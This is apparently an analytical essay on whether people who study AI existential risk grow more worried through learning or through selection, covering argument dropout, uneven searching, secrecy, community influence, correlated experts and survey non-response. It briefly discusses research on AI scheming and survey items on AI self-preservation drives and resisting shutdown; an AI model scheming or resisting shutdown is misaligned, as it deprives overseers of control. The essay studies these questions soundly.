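A fairer test would ask both newcomers to state the argument in terms its defenders accept and the best objection in terms sceptics accept, since neither task requires agreement. Questions about familiarity with particular ideas, like those in Field's survey, also allow for someone who knows an idea well and thinks it is wrong. But no test of knowledge can correct for dropout, because a doubter who left after the first argument would fail a test on the fifth.

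### Arguments with no visible flaw

Many people who leave can't say what is wrong with the argument they are rejecting. In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, the philosopher Jeremy Fantl denies that people in this position have a general obligation to find the mistake or change their minds, though a believer may feel that they do. He discusses arguments that a person finds "apparently flawless", meaning that the person has spent significant time on the argument, finds every step compelling and can't locate an error. On his account, being open-minded towards an argument includes being willing to lose some confidence in your own view when you find the argument apparently flawless, and he thinks that people often shouldn't be willing to do so.

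Some of Fantl's examples are uncontroversial. A person who can't find the trick in a proof that 1 equals 0 still knows that it doesn't, and a person who can't solve the ancient paradoxes of motion still knows that things move. Fantl extends the point to disputed questions in science, politics and religion, because failing to find a flaw in an argument is often weak evidence that the argument is sound. It is weakest when the person would probably have missed the flaw anyway. For example, someone who has never studied Bayesian statistics should expect to be fooled by a misleading argument that uses it.

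Suppose a novice would find no flaw in 95% of sound arguments and in 80% of misleading ones. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so a novice who gave a conclusion a 10% chance should raise that to about 12% after failing to find a flaw in the argument for it. An expert who would find no flaw in the same share of sound arguments, but in only 20% of misleading ones, should move from 10% to about 35%. A layperson who hears the case for AI catastrophe, has no answer to it and remains mostly unconvinced may therefore be responding sensibly.

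Fantl's stronger claim, that a person can be right not to budge at all, is harder to apply to AI. It covers people who already know that the conclusion is false, on grounds they are competent to judge. He suggests that people who find it obvious that psychic powers don't exist might be drawing on a lifetime of experience. Many people find the idea that AI could kill everyone equally absurd, but their experience is of machines that were less capable than their users in most respects, which is a poor guide to machines that are more capable. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe doesn't claim to know that it won't happen, so Fantl's defence of closed-mindedness doesn't apply to that estimate. Fantl also accepts that people sometimes lose knowledge when they meet an apparently flawless argument.

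He also argues that people often shouldn't engage at all with arguments they know to be misleading. A sceptic who took this advice about AI might be behaving reasonably, but if many did, the people left studying the question would be even more uniformly worried. (Some sceptics have stayed for weeks and remained sceptical, so the loss is not total.)

Fantl's warning to novices applies just as much to those who are convinced. A beginner who finds the first argument for AI risk flawless has little reason to trust that reaction, yet in Trammell's model it determines whether the beginner continues. The first and largest dropout therefore happens when people are least able to judge the arguments. Those who later become expert enough to notice a flaw in the first argument mostly accepted it as beginners, and they may have little reason to recheck it.

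Fantl recommends that academic authors present the opposing case in full, partly because this teaches readers the skills to judge the author's own argument. Readers with that training who still can't find a flaw have less excuse for dismissing the argument. If they do find one, it is harder to attribute their objection to a lack of engagement.

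## Which arguments get made, and what joining a community does to belief

Assigning people at random to study AI risk would rule out self-selection, and making sure they all finished the reading would rule out selective dropout. But they could still read only the arguments that someone had chosen to write down, and they would probably discuss them with colleagues who already had opinions.

### Uneven searching

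In his "skepticism braindump" essay, Sempere argues that a small, intelligent community has spent significant time producing convincing arguments about AGI, while no community has put the same effort into looking for counterarguments. Even a fair reader of the whole literature would then see a lopsided sample. Sempere doesn't think this requires dishonesty, just as it doesn't take a conspiracy to explain the many medieval proofs of God.

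The imbalance also affects conversations. Sempere paraphrases some very worried people as saying that they have to win newcomers over one at a time because each has a different reason for rejecting their view. A newcomer with two objections meets a group that has been preparing replies for years, and nobody considers all the newcomers' objections together.

Suppose there are 100 possible arguments for worry and 100 for calm, all equally strong. Each argument for worry multiplies a reader's odds of catastrophe by 1.05, and each argument for calm divides them by 1.05. Someone who starts at 10% and reads all 200 should finish at 10%. Now suppose each round of searching on one side finds 5% of that side's undiscovered arguments, and people do ten rounds for worry for every round for calm.

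| Rounds of searching for calm | Arguments for calm found | Arguments for worry found | Estimate of a reader who takes them at face value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 40 | 38% |
| 10 | 40 | 99 | 66% |
| 50 | 92 | 100 | 14% |
| 100 | 99 | 100 | 10% |

A reader who knows how people gathered the arguments can correct for this. In the top row, people found 40 arguments in ten rounds and 5 in one round, as we would expect if each side had 100 arguments to find, so this reader stays at 10%. Someone who doesn't know the search was uneven moves to 38%, even if they judge every argument correctly.

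Readers can also correct too much. If people had searched equally hard on both sides and found 40 arguments for worry and 5 for calm, the imbalance would be evidence of danger, and a reader who blamed it on uneven effort would wrongly dismiss that evidence. Sempere's forecasting group, Samotsvety, discussed a similar case, and one comparison was with Christian apologetics, which has more full-time defenders than full-time critics. But defenders of evolution, who were right, once built up similar collections of replies to creationists.

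Sempere lists several weaknesses of his own essay. Putting his unease into words might have led him to rationalise it. He mixes controversial points with obvious ones. He is largely reacting to views he encountered between 2016 and 2019 and had not fully digested, and perhaps nobody holds them now. He also wonders whether he has made it impossible for other people's arguments to change his mind. He is arguing against near-certainty about catastrophe. His own estimate was around 10%, and he still considers the risk important.

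### Bensinger's replies

Rob Bensinger, who worked on research communications at MIRI, replied in the comments that selection exists, but that this is trivially true because every widespread claim is subject to some. He gives the example that people presumably say twelve-syllable sentences slightly less often than eleven-syllable ones, because the longer ones are more cumbersome, but this doesn't stop anyone from judging whether a twelve-syllable sentence is true. When people have argued about a question for decades and both sides have plenty of advocates, he thinks selection usually means that a reader needs a few more minutes to find the main arguments.

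He also thinks uneven effort matters less as a debate gets older. Even if people worked ten times as hard to find new reasons to worry as to find new reasons to relax, the imbalance would matter much less for the thousandth argument than for the tenth. The bottom two rows of the table support him. But the second row shows that the bias can get worse before it gets better, because people may have found nearly all the arguments for worry while most of the arguments for calm are still undiscovered. The age of a debate therefore reduces the bias only if people have also found most of the good objections.

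The table omits two considerations, one that supports Bensinger's case and one that weakens it. People probably find the strongest arguments first, which supports it. But AI keeps changing, and Sempere notes that many of the early arguments he absorbed were about systems quite unlike those built with deep learning, the method behind current AI. If old arguments have to be reassessed and new ones keep appearing, the debate is at an earlier stage than it seems.

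Bensinger suspects that people may have put more effort into arguing against AI risk than for it, but that the effort was shallower. People who want to win a chat at the water cooler or write a popular editorial look for different arguments than people who work on the question full-time. This partly concedes Sempere's point, since a thousand casual critics may all miss an objection that takes years to work out.

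Sempere also observed that MIRI employed Bensinger in research communications, while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" was paying anyone to say that MIRI was wrong. Bensinger pointed to his long published list of reasons to worry less. He added that MIRI's original goal was to reach AGI as quickly as possible, and that it decided AGI was dangerous only after its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, examined his own assumptions more closely. Bensinger also said that Peter Thiel, an investor and MIRI's first big donor, stopped supporting it after concluding that it had become too gloomy.

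Another commenter thought that one hopeful post counted for little compared with everything MIRI had written about the dangers. Bensinger rightly replied that the number of warnings couldn't show bias by itself, because people who had correctly concluded that the risk was high would also write mostly warnings. A better test is what an organisation does when the arguments go against what it wants to believe. MIRI's early change of mind is some evidence that it could follow such arguments, but weaker evidence that it would change its mind again now that its staff have spent years warning about AI.

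Bensinger considers selection a "nontrivial but minor factor", and thinks the most important selection effect makes people less worried about AI. Outsiders would most naturally defer to machine learning researchers, who greatly outnumber the people working on existential risk. He thinks these researchers' financial and social incentives mostly push them to argue that their work isn't dangerous. Bensinger and Sempere also agree about some evidence. Sempere says that experimental results, mathematical proofs and very compelling arguments would still change his mind, but that he discounts weak or fuzzy arguments much more. This is sensible, because an uneven search for arguments affects how many a reader sees but can't make an invalid proof valid.

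### Arguments that people keep to themselves

Some people who worry about AI believe the published case for high risk is weaker than it could be, because the strongest arguments are dangerous to share. One such argument might be that building an AI that kills everyone is easier than it looks, since a developer only needs to solve a few named problems and combine the solutions. Anyone who believed this would have a good reason not to publish it.

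The LessWrong post *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* uses the word "exfohazard" for information that is harmless for an individual to know but dangerous if it becomes widely known. Its main example is an insight into how to make AI more capable. It recommends that researchers consider other people's views of what is dangerous as well as their own, which would keep even more arguments private.

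Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a strong argument of this kind exists. If people shared such arguments freely, the reader might have a 90% chance of having heard it by now, so not having heard it should lower the estimate to 9%. If people kept nine out of ten such arguments to themselves, the reader would have only a 9% chance of having heard it, and the estimate should fall only to 48%.

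Learning about the secrecy therefore removes a reason for calm without adding a reason for worry, since the estimate never rises above 50%. An argument that nobody else can check also deserves little weight, because almost any group could claim to have one. A researcher with private reasons could at least publish an estimate and say roughly how much of it depends on those reasons.

AI companies also hold things back for more ordinary reasons. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. A former researcher there said that the bar was "much, much lower" for claims about how good AI would be than for discussion of its downsides. This kind of review makes the published literature more reassuring. Bensinger similarly thinks that MIRI has understated its worry more often than it has overstated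 it. The effects of uneven searching and secrecy could partly cancel out, but nobody in these exchanges measured either, so we can't assume that they do.

### Influence after entry

New entrants to the field also learn from the people around them. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes a community that develops and passes on its ideas through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. It gives the hypothetical example of a computer science student who joins a club that reads *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about AI and humanity's future, and takes a job building language models in order to reduce the risk from AI. By then, one community has influenced the student's reading, career and sense of what matters.

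Colleagues and funders can reinforce the same ideas. Transformer reports that safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area often have close friends and partners in the same field, and that Coefficient Giving has given groups "navigating transformative AI" more than $205 million since January 2024. The field depends less on one donor than it once did, because government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*. A researcher who stops believing in the danger may disappoint friends as well as an employer.

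A sense of mission can also affect how researchers interpret evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Some researchers raised their apes like children and saw meaning in signs that might have been random. The psychologist Herb Terrace began as an enthusiast, but when he went through recordings of his chimp Nim, he found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs.

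Summerfield and colleagues suggest that concerned safety researchers might also over-interpret what they see. They ask for proper control conditions because they take the risks seriously. Terrace's example shows that a committed insider can discover that his field is wrong, though having recordings to check helped him.

Sempere is suspicious of how often people become more worried about AI after moving to the Bay Area. He thinks isolating people from their normal surroundings makes them easier to persuade of many things, true or false. Bensinger accepts that there is some social distortion there but thinks there is more elsewhere, in the opposite direction. The idea of AI killing everyone sounds like science fiction, and he found that having time and peers to discuss it with helped him judge the arguments on their merits. Sempere replies that the community's distortions might be concentrated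 on AI. If either account is right, we would expect people who move to become more worried, so we can't tell from that change alone which one is correct.

### Ten colleagues and ten independent judges

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, sets out when a second person's agreement should count as extra evidence. Suppose that X is worried about AI and Y has learned from X. Y's worry adds something only if

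P(Y worried | X worried, risk serious) > P(Y worried | X worried, risk not serious)

If Y copies everything X believes, both probabilities are 1 and Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing by agreeing with X 80% of the time regardless of the facts. Y does add something by listening critically, because Y might notice a mistake that X missed.

Suppose an independent judge has a 60% chance of being worried if the risk is serious and a 40% chance if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Suppose also that each colleague who listens critically to a worried judge has an 84% chance of agreeing if the risk is serious and an 80% chance if it isn't, and that the colleagues don't otherwise influence one another.

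| Ten worried people | Combined likelihood ratio | An initial estimate of 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent judges | 58 | 87% |
| One judge and nine critical colleagues | 2.3 | 21% |
| One judge and nine followers | 1.5 | 14% |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, state the general result that a group of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. If people are equally accurate and each pair of their errors has correlation *r*, *n* people are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. If *r* is 0.5, ten people are worth 1.8 and a thousand are worth just under 2.

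This is hard to apply to AI risk because nobody knows how correlated the sources are. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) shows that with two possible states of the world and two possible actions, the safest strategy is to rely on one source and ignore the rest. That strategy protects against the worst possible correlation, so it is more cautious than most readers need to be.

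Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that people were treating one another's views on AI timelines as independent when everything they knew came from the same ten or so people. In a survey that October, reported in *Deference on AI timelines*, 91 forum users named the people they deferred to most. The most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, each at least twice as common as any other answer. Karnofsky was among the next most common answers, and the survey's organisers put him and Cotra in one cluster because their views relied on similar assumptions or arguments.

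This fits Clarke's suspicion only partly, since many respondents said they relied on their own judgment. The respondents had volunteered, and the line between deferring to someone and being persuaded by them is vague. The survey also asked about timelines, and people could rely on the same source for those while disagreeing about the danger.

Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. If careful people are choosy about whom they follow, for example, a large following is some evidence that the leader is reliable. That would help the argument from close study only if newcomers to AI safety chose their mentors for good judgment and not because they already agreed with them.

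Agreement among sceptics needs the same discount. Ten independent sceptics who were as reliable as the judges in the table would lower a 10% estimate to 0.2%, but one sceptic and nine followers would lower it only to 7%. Machine learning researchers also share teachers, employers and conferences, and many may have picked up their field's attitude to extinction without examining the question. Researchers who study AI's present-day harms, some of whom are critical of the focus on extinction, are a close group too. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, found that safety and ethics researchers cluster within their own fields and that the links between the two fields are fragile.

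Shared funding can also affect a whole group. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Research funded by AI companies, or by donors worried about AI, could have a similar problem.

A large group may therefore deserve less weight than a small one. In the example, three sceptics who reached their views independently would have a combined ratio of 3.4 against serious risk, more than the 2.3 in favour from a worried judge and nine critical colleagues. Three independent worried people would outweigh ten equally close-knit sceptics by the same margin.

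## What surveys say about study and concern

AI researchers who have thought more about the effects of advanced AI are, on average, somewhat more worried about them. In a 2023 survey, those who had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median probability of 9% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little or very little.

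These figures come from AI Impacts, which has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences four times, most recently in 2024. AI Impacts had not yet published the 2024 results in October 2025, when its *FAQ* on the survey's methods appeared. In the 2023 round, 2,778 researchers responded, or 15% of those contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the final analysis of that round. AI has advanced a great deal since October 2023, so the answers are evidence only of what researchers believed then.

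### How much thought counts as "a lot"

The survey asked how much thought people had given to the "social impacts of smarter-than-human machines" and gave an example for each of the five possible answers. "A little" meant the subject had come up in conversation a few times. "A lot" meant having thought enough to have views of one's own. Only "a great deal", chosen by 10.3% of respondents, meant a particular interest.

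The comparison is therefore mostly between researchers who have hardly thought about the subject and researchers who have an opinion about it. The gap might be wider for people who have studied AI risk for months, but the published medians combine the answers "a lot" and "a great deal", so they can't show whether it is.

Grace and colleagues write that thinking more about a topic presumably improves predictions about it, but they caution that people may also think a lot about AI because they are already concerned.

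### A larger gap that is probably an error

The appendix to the same paper contains a far more striking comparison, based on a different question. Respondents imagined machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". According to one table, 34% of the 621 people who had thought little or very little assigned more than 10% to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 71% of the 1,113 who had thought a lot or a great deal.

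The 71% figure is almost certainly wrong. If 71% of a group put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, the group's median must also be above 10%. But another table in the appendix gives a median of 5%, both for people who had thought more and for those who had thought less.

The survey's overall total supports the same conclusion. About 1,020 of the 2,704 respondents to this question (38%) gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The two groups in the table would account for about 1,000 of them, leaving about 20 among the 970 or so people who had thought "a moderate amount". It is hard to believe that the share of worried people would be 34% among those who had thought little, 2% among those who had thought a moderate amount, and 71% among those who had thought a lot.

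The group sizes may also have been swapped, given how few people had thought a great deal about the subject. But 1,113 is possible if about three quarters of that group chose "a lot", and swapping the sizes back would not remove the conflict with the medians. The preprint of the same title by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) has the same two tables, so the contradiction predates the journal version.

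AI Impacts describes the numbers from people who have thought more as "similar and somewhat higher". That description fits medians of 5% and 9% much better than it fits 34% and 71%. The anonymised answers are public, so anyone could recalculate the table, but until someone does, the medians are the safer figures.

### Experience in AI and exposure over time

AI researchers with long experience aren't more worried than others. 58% of all respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or higher, compared with 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations and 48% of those who had spent at least 20 years in their current field. This counts against Graham's version of the argument, but it is little evidence about people who have studied the risk closely, since a researcher can spend 20 years on computer vision without reading anything about extinction.

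The earlier rounds provide a rough test of whether hearing the arguments changes minds. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT appeared and many prominent researchers signed public letters about the dangers of AI. Most AI researchers must have heard more about AI risk that year than ever before. Yet the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the average answers to the direct questions about extinction barely moved. The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

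Casual exposure therefore doesn't seem to have had a large effect on the typical researcher's estimate. It may have had more effect on priorities, since the share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. However, different people answered each time, and the effect of a year of headlines may differ from the effect of close study.

### Familiarity with the ideas

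Field measured study more directly, by asking 111 AI experts how well they knew particular ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, which predicts that capable systems will tend to resist being shut down. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (The abstract says that just 21% "had heard of" it, which is too low.)

Participants who knew the idea better were less likely to agree that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. With only 111 participants, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.04, which is almost no relationship, to −0.40.

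Another idea was scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems that are becoming more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew the idea well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

Much of this may be due to the safety researchers in the sample. Most of them came from ERA:AI, a Cambridge fellowship where Field was working on the survey. They differed sharply from the other participants on some statements, which everyone rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

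| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Every average Field reports for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements. People who apply for a fellowship in AI safety are likely both to know its vocabulary and to worry about AI, and even a few of them can produce a correlation in a small sample. If safety researchers were 8% of the sample and 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence than everyone else, they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.16, even if familiarity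 made no difference among the other 92%.

The result for scalable oversight is slightly more robust. Judging from the percentages, about 26 people knew the idea, and four of them thought we could always turn AIs off. None of the seven safety researchers can have thought this, because a single rating of 4 would have raised their average above 1.29. If all seven were among the 26, removing them would leave four out of 19, or 21%, which is still well below 41%. But 19 people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

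### Whether unfamiliarity explains scepticism

Field infers that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with its premises. If he is right, the typical researcher's lack of concern is weak evidence against the risk, much as Karnofsky's account implied.

Field's data give his inference only limited support. The statement about self-preservation drives is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. If academics were sceptical because they hadn't met the argument, they should be much less likely than safety researchers to accept its conclusion. But the two groups' averages, 3.35 and 3.71, are close, and with only seven safety researchers the difference could easily be chance. About half of all participants agreed with the statement, though most barely knew the term "instrumental convergence". The groups disagree far more about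 how serious the danger is, and unfamiliarity with this one idea doesn't explain that.

Unfamiliarity does not rule out concern either. 63% of participants were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 40% were unfamiliar with the concept and still agreed. Some participants also gave reasons for their doubts. One disputed a premise, writing that intelligence and autonomy are independent and that current language models have no motivations or objectives of their own.

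Self-selection could also produce the correlation, since a researcher who finds AI catastrophe absurd has little reason to learn the terminology. (Field also assigned short readings at random, a more direct test, and opinions moved little.)

AI researchers tend to make the opposite inference. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% of 671 respondents thought concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Each side suspects that the other hasn't read the relevant research, and Field's results offer some support for both suspicions. The safety researchers' slight disadvantage in machine learning was clearest for harder concepts such as Markov random fields (a type of statistical model), and it may partly reflect experience, since the academics had typically worked in the field longer.

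### Who answers a survey

Both surveys could have non-response bias, which arises when people who answer a survey differ from people who don't. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and 24 of his 111 participants left before the final third of the survey. He acknowledges that experts already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to take part.

The AI Impacts survey has the same problem on a larger scale, with a response rate of 15%. Some medical journals ask for at least 60%, although surveys with very long invitation lists usually get much less. Of those who responded, 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If we assume nothing about the 85% who didn't respond, the share among all invited researchers could be anywhere from 6% to 91%. Reasonable assumptions narrow this range a lot. The next table shows what the 38% would imply if these concerned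 researchers had been more or less likely than others to respond.

| Response rate of concerned researchers, as a multiple of everyone else's | True share of concerned researchers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 1 | 38% |
| 1.5 | 29% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 3 | 17% |

AI Impacts tried to keep this multiple close to 1. It offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, sent repeated reminders, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of the people who opened the survey, 15% left without answering anything, and extinction was first mentioned on the third page. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people can have left because the questions about risk annoyed them.

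Respondents still seem to have been unusual. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. If concern had affected responding as much as working in academia did, the true share would be about 27%. People in the AI safety community were probably more eager than others to take part, and a few wrote to check that their colleagues had received invitations.

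Some sceptics may also have declined to answer on principle. In 2024, AI Impacts asked non-respondents for their reasons. Only 12 replied, and two of them partly wanted to avoid helping causes they disliked, such as advocacy for slowing AI down. AI Impacts takes this as a hint that perhaps 10% of non-respondents have such motives. Even if all of them were unconcerned, the true share of concerned researchers would be about 35%, as long as the other non-respondents resembled the respondents.

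Some of the bias may make concern look lower than it is. People in Asia were less likely to respond, and respondents who earned their first degree there gave a higher median probability of extinction, 10% rather than 5%.

AI Impacts' best defence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject also gave a median of 5%. Someone who has barely considered smarter-than-human machines is unlikely to fill in a survey because of strong feelings about them. This is a good reason to think that enthusiasts don't account for the headline median, but selection bias could still affect the comparison between people who have thought more about the subject and people who have thought less.

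Suppose 30% of researchers are concerned, regardless of how much they have thought about AI. Those who have thought little have no strong feelings, so 15% of them respond whether or not they are concerned. Among those who have thought a lot, 18% of the concerned and 12% of the unconcerned respond. The survey would then find that 39% of those who had thought a lot were concerned, compared with 30% of the others. The nine-point gap would come entirely from who responded. The real gap in medians is also modest, so a modest bias could account for a good part of it.

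A larger survey wouldn't solve the problem of non-response bias. In 2025, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London published a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, about 53% more than AI Impacts had reached. For a result like 38%, the larger sample lowers the margin of sampling error from about 1.8 percentage points to 1.5. But according to AI Impacts, the response rate was 4%, and O'Donovan and colleagues reported no efforts to reduce or measure non-response bias. AI Impacts ran a rival survey, and its own response rate was also low. Still, with 96% not responding, non-response could bias the result by far more than the 0.3 points gained from the larger sample.

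A better check would be to pay a random subset of researchers much more than $50 and see whether their answers differ, as AI Impacts suggests. If a higher response rate brought in many more unconcerned people, that would suggest the existing results overstate concern.

### Three histories behind one result

Even if everyone answered, a survey taken at one moment couldn't separate a learning effect from selection. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 researchers, all of whom respond, 400 have studied AI risk and 200 of them (50%) are worried. Of the 600 who haven't studied it, 120 (20%) are worried. At least three histories could have led to this result.

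| History | Worried before anyone studied | Worried people who took up study | Unworried people who took up study | Effect of study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 320 | 200 | 200 | Nobody changes their mind |
| Learning only | 200 | 80 | 320 | 120 people become worried |
| Strong selection, and study reassures people | 440 | 320 | 80 | 120 people stop worrying |

In the bottom row, studying the arguments makes people less worried, but those who have studied them are still two and a half times as likely to be worried as everyone else. Surveying a million researchers would make the 50% and 20% estimates more precise, but all three histories would still fit them.

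Adjusting for age, employer or country would help only if those characteristics accounted for why people began studying AI risk. What each person believed beforehand matters most, and neither AI Impacts nor Field could observe it. Asking people to recall those beliefs would be a poor substitute, since someone who now finds the danger obvious may well misremember what they thought ten years ago.

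## How a study could separate learning from selection

In the hypothetical survey of 1,000 researchers, 400 had studied AI risk. Under the three histories that could explain the results, 200, 80 or 320 of those 400 were already worried before they began studying it. Asking them at the start would have shown which history was the real one.

The cheapest improvement on a survey is to ask people for their views before they study AI risk, but they still choose whether to study it. A researcher can reduce the effect of that choice by offering paid study to a random half of a group, or remove it by assigning people to study and ensuring that they all finish. These two designs cost more, but their results are more trustworthy.

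### Asking people before they start

A before-and-after study has to count changes of mind in both directions. Suppose 100 people take a course on AI risk, and 40 of them are concerned at the start. By the end, 12 of the 60 unconcerned people have become concerned, and 10 of the 40 concerned people no longer are. The organisers could truthfully report 12 converts, but the concerned share has risen only from 40% to 42%.

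The philosophy of religion is again a useful real case. De Cruz lists three surveys in which roughly 60% to 73% of the specialists were theists, compared with 12% to 24% of other philosophers. The gap has lasted. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report that 18.9% of the philosophers who answered their 2020 survey accepted or leaned towards theism. Among the philosophers of religion, the figure was 69.5%, according to the online essay *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*

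That essay applies the argument from close study to whether God exists. It argues that if any philosophers are experts on the question, they are the ones who have studied the arguments in the most depth. It grants that theists may be more likely to choose philosophy of religion, but adds that religious students may also avoid philosophy as a whole because they expect it to be hostile to them. Survey percentages can't show how much either process matters.

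De Cruz's question about changes of belief is more informative. Among her respondents, 17 had lost their religious belief and 13 had gained one, which might suggest that study slightly favours atheism. Rasmussen (2022), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make You an Atheist?*, objects that comparing these counts doesn't account for how many of the respondents were theists.

De Cruz's figures allow a rough correction. She reports that 11 of the 85 current theists used to be atheists or agnostics, and 12 of the 33 current atheists and agnostics used to be religious. So 86 of these 118 people started out religious and 32 did not.

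| Starting belief | Now theist | Now atheist or agnostic | Share who changed sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious (86 people) | 74 | 12 | 14% |
| Atheist or agnostic (32 people) | 11 | 21 | 34% |

De Cruz compares the current groups and finds that atheists and agnostics are more likely than theists to be converts (36% against 13%). But measuring the effect of study requires comparing people by their starting beliefs, and those who started as non-believers were more than twice as likely to change sides as those who started religious. Nearly equal numbers moved in each direction, since 86 people were religious at the start and 85 are theists now, which again suggests selection.

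This conclusion depends heavily on who is missing from the survey. Suppose another 20 believers had lost their faith while studying and then left the field, so De Cruz never heard from them. Of 138 people, 106 (77%) would have started out religious and 85 (62%) would have ended up religious. Studying would have lowered the share of believers by 15 points, but the survey would have shown almost no change. Her respondents were also recalling beliefs they had held years or decades earlier. A researcher could avoid both problems by recording beliefs at the start and then tracking everyone down, including those who had left.

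The researcher also needs to follow individuals and not just totals. Bourget and Chalmers compared the answers that the same people gave in 2009 and 2020. Most of the net swings were under 2%, which they take as support for the common impression that philosophers rarely change their views. But the net swing would be zero even if a tenth of philosophers had moved in each direction. In De Cruz's sample, 23 of the 118 people changed sides, while the total changed by one.

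Even a perfect record of how people's views changed can't show what caused the changes. Anyone who studied AI risk between the summers of 2022 and 2023 also lived through the release of ChatGPT, which could itself have changed their views. A comparison group of people who weren't studying would help, but if those people had chosen not to study, the two groups' views might have diverged anyway, because someone who signs up for a course on AI risk may already be getting more worried.

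### Offering study to a random half

Suppose 2,000 people agree to answer questions about AI. A researcher picks 1,000 of them at random and offers to pay them to study AI risk for three months. Of those offered, 60% accept, and 10% of the other 1,000 study the subject on their own. At the end, 34% of the people who received the offer are concerned, compared with 29% of those who did not.

The researcher should compare everyone who received the offer, including the 400 people who turned the money down, with everyone who didn't. The offers were made at random, so any difference between the two halves beyond ordinary luck must come from the offer. The offer raised concern by 5 percentage points.

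That figure understates the effect of studying, because the offer changed what only some people did. It raised the share who studied from 10% to 60%, or by 50 points. In each 1,000 people, then, 500 more studied and 50 more ended up concerned. For the people whom the offer moved to study, the effect of study was

5 points / 0.5 = 10 points

The following breakdown is one that would produce these results.

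| How people respond to an offer | People in each half | Concerned at the end, with the offer | Concerned at the end, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study either way | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Study only if offered | 500 | 200 | 150 |
| Never study | 400 | 70 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 340 | 290 |

In a survey of the half without the offer, 70 of the 100 people who had studied AI risk would be concerned (70%), compared with 220 of the other 900 (24%). The 46-point gap is nearly five times the true effect of 10 points, and most of it reflects who chose to study.

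Dividing by 0.5 is valid only if the offer affects concern solely by getting people to study. This could easily be false. Some people may conclude that AI catastrophe is a real danger just because a research institute is willing to pay them to read about it. Suppose the offer made 20 people in 1,000 concerned in this way. Study would then account for only 30 of the 50 extra concerned people, and its effect would be 6 points instead of 10. The bias is larger when the offer gets fewer people to study. If the offer had raised the share who studied by only 10 points, the same 20 people would have inflated the estimate by 20 points instead of 4.

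The calculation also assumes that the offer doesn't put anyone off studying, as it might with someone who would have read about AI out of curiosity but dislikes being paid to have opinions. The result applies only to people who studied because of the offer. It doesn't cover the 40% who refused even when offered payment, and they may include the firmest sceptics.

The division also magnifies random error. With 1,000 people in each half, the usual margin of error puts the effect of the offer between about 1 and 9 points, so the effect of study could be between about 2 and 18 points. With 100 people in each half, the researcher could not tell whether study raised or lowered concern.

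An experiment on teaching the ethics of eating meat shows how badly an attempt to separate learning from selection can go wrong. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, had one group of university students read and discuss an argument against eating factory-farmed meat, and offered them an optional video on the subject. Another group studied charitable giving. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

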